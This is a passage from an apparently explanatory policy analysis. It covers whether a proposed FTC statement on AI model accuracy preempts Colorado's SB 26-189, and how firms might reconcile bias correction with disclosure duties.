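Some opponents of the notice share the administration's view of state regulation. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, warns in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that companies cannot build fifty versions of a model, so the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. But it wants Congress to deal with this and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

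Inserra and colleagues also think that SB 26-189 burdens free speech. They fear that the FTC will replace many regulators of speech with one, and that a later commission with different politics will use the same power. For example, a company might emphasise biology in answers about sex and gender, and then face an FTC that considers this inaccurate. The worry is reasonable for chatbots. Their objection to Colorado's law is less convincing, because they treat a decision to refuse a loan as if it were an opinion.

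### Whether the FTC Act overrides Colorado's law

The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the commissioners need to show that the two conflict. One kind of conflict arises when a company cannot obey both laws. But the commissioners let companies avoid deception by disclosing their aims, and Colorado does not forbid disclosure, so a provider could comply with both laws by correcting its model and telling the bank. Sayyed (2026) considers the disclosure option sensible and observes that it undermines the argument for preemption.

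The other kind arises when a state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes. Moriarty says the commissioners rely on this idea, and recalls that Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. It is hard to see how a law that requires notices to consumers obstructs a law against deceiving them. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains that courts also start by presuming that federal law leaves state law in place, and the ACLU cites a Supreme Court ruling that an agency's mere assertion of an obstacle is not enough. The FTC would probably lose this argument in court. The notice is worded cautiously, since preemption "to the extent" of a conflict leaves open whether any conflict exists.

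### Following the 2021 and 2026 positions together

A firm can follow both documents by testing its model for bias, as Jillson advised, correcting what it finds, and telling its customers about any correction that reduces accuracy. Jillson also told firms to be open and not to exaggerate, so the two documents are consistent on honesty. A provider could write in its instructions: "We removed postcode from this model to reduce its effect on ethnic minorities. Its error rate rose from 10% to 10.5%." A bank that reads this has no grounds for complaint under the 2026 theory.

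Disclosure carries risks, however. A provider that announces a separate cut-off for one ethnic group gives potential plaintiffs evidence of disparate treatment. Even a lawful correction may draw scrutiny from an administration that dislikes "so-called 'equity'". The Lawyers' Committee expects some companies to respond by doing less to comply with civil-rights law.

Firms' incentives have changed more than their formal duties. In 2021 a firm that left its model biased had reason to fear the FTC. In a policy statement of August 2026, the commissioners gave up discrimination claims under Section 5. A firm that isn't a lender and makes no claims about fairness now has much less to fear from the agency if it leaves the bias in place, but it may face a deception claim if it corrects the bias without disclosing it. EPIC thinks the FTC is pushing companies to break civil-rights law, and considers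 algorithmic discrimination itself an unfair practice under the FTC Act. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue over the bias.

### The position before 1 January 2027

The FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed. A final version would set out for companies how the commissioners read the FTC Act, but it would not bind a court or repeal a state law.

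SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In late July, Arnold & Porter was still waiting for the attorney general's rules, which should explain when a model "materially influences" a decision and what a company must tell someone it has refused. The law firm advised companies to prepare for the January date despite the FTC's objection. Enforcement may start later because, according to PPC Land, the April order in the xAI case also stops the attorney general from enforcing any law that amends SB 24-205 until the rules are complete and the court has ruled on the challenge. That wording may not cover a law that repealed and replaced the original, so a Colorado bank would be unwise to rely on it.
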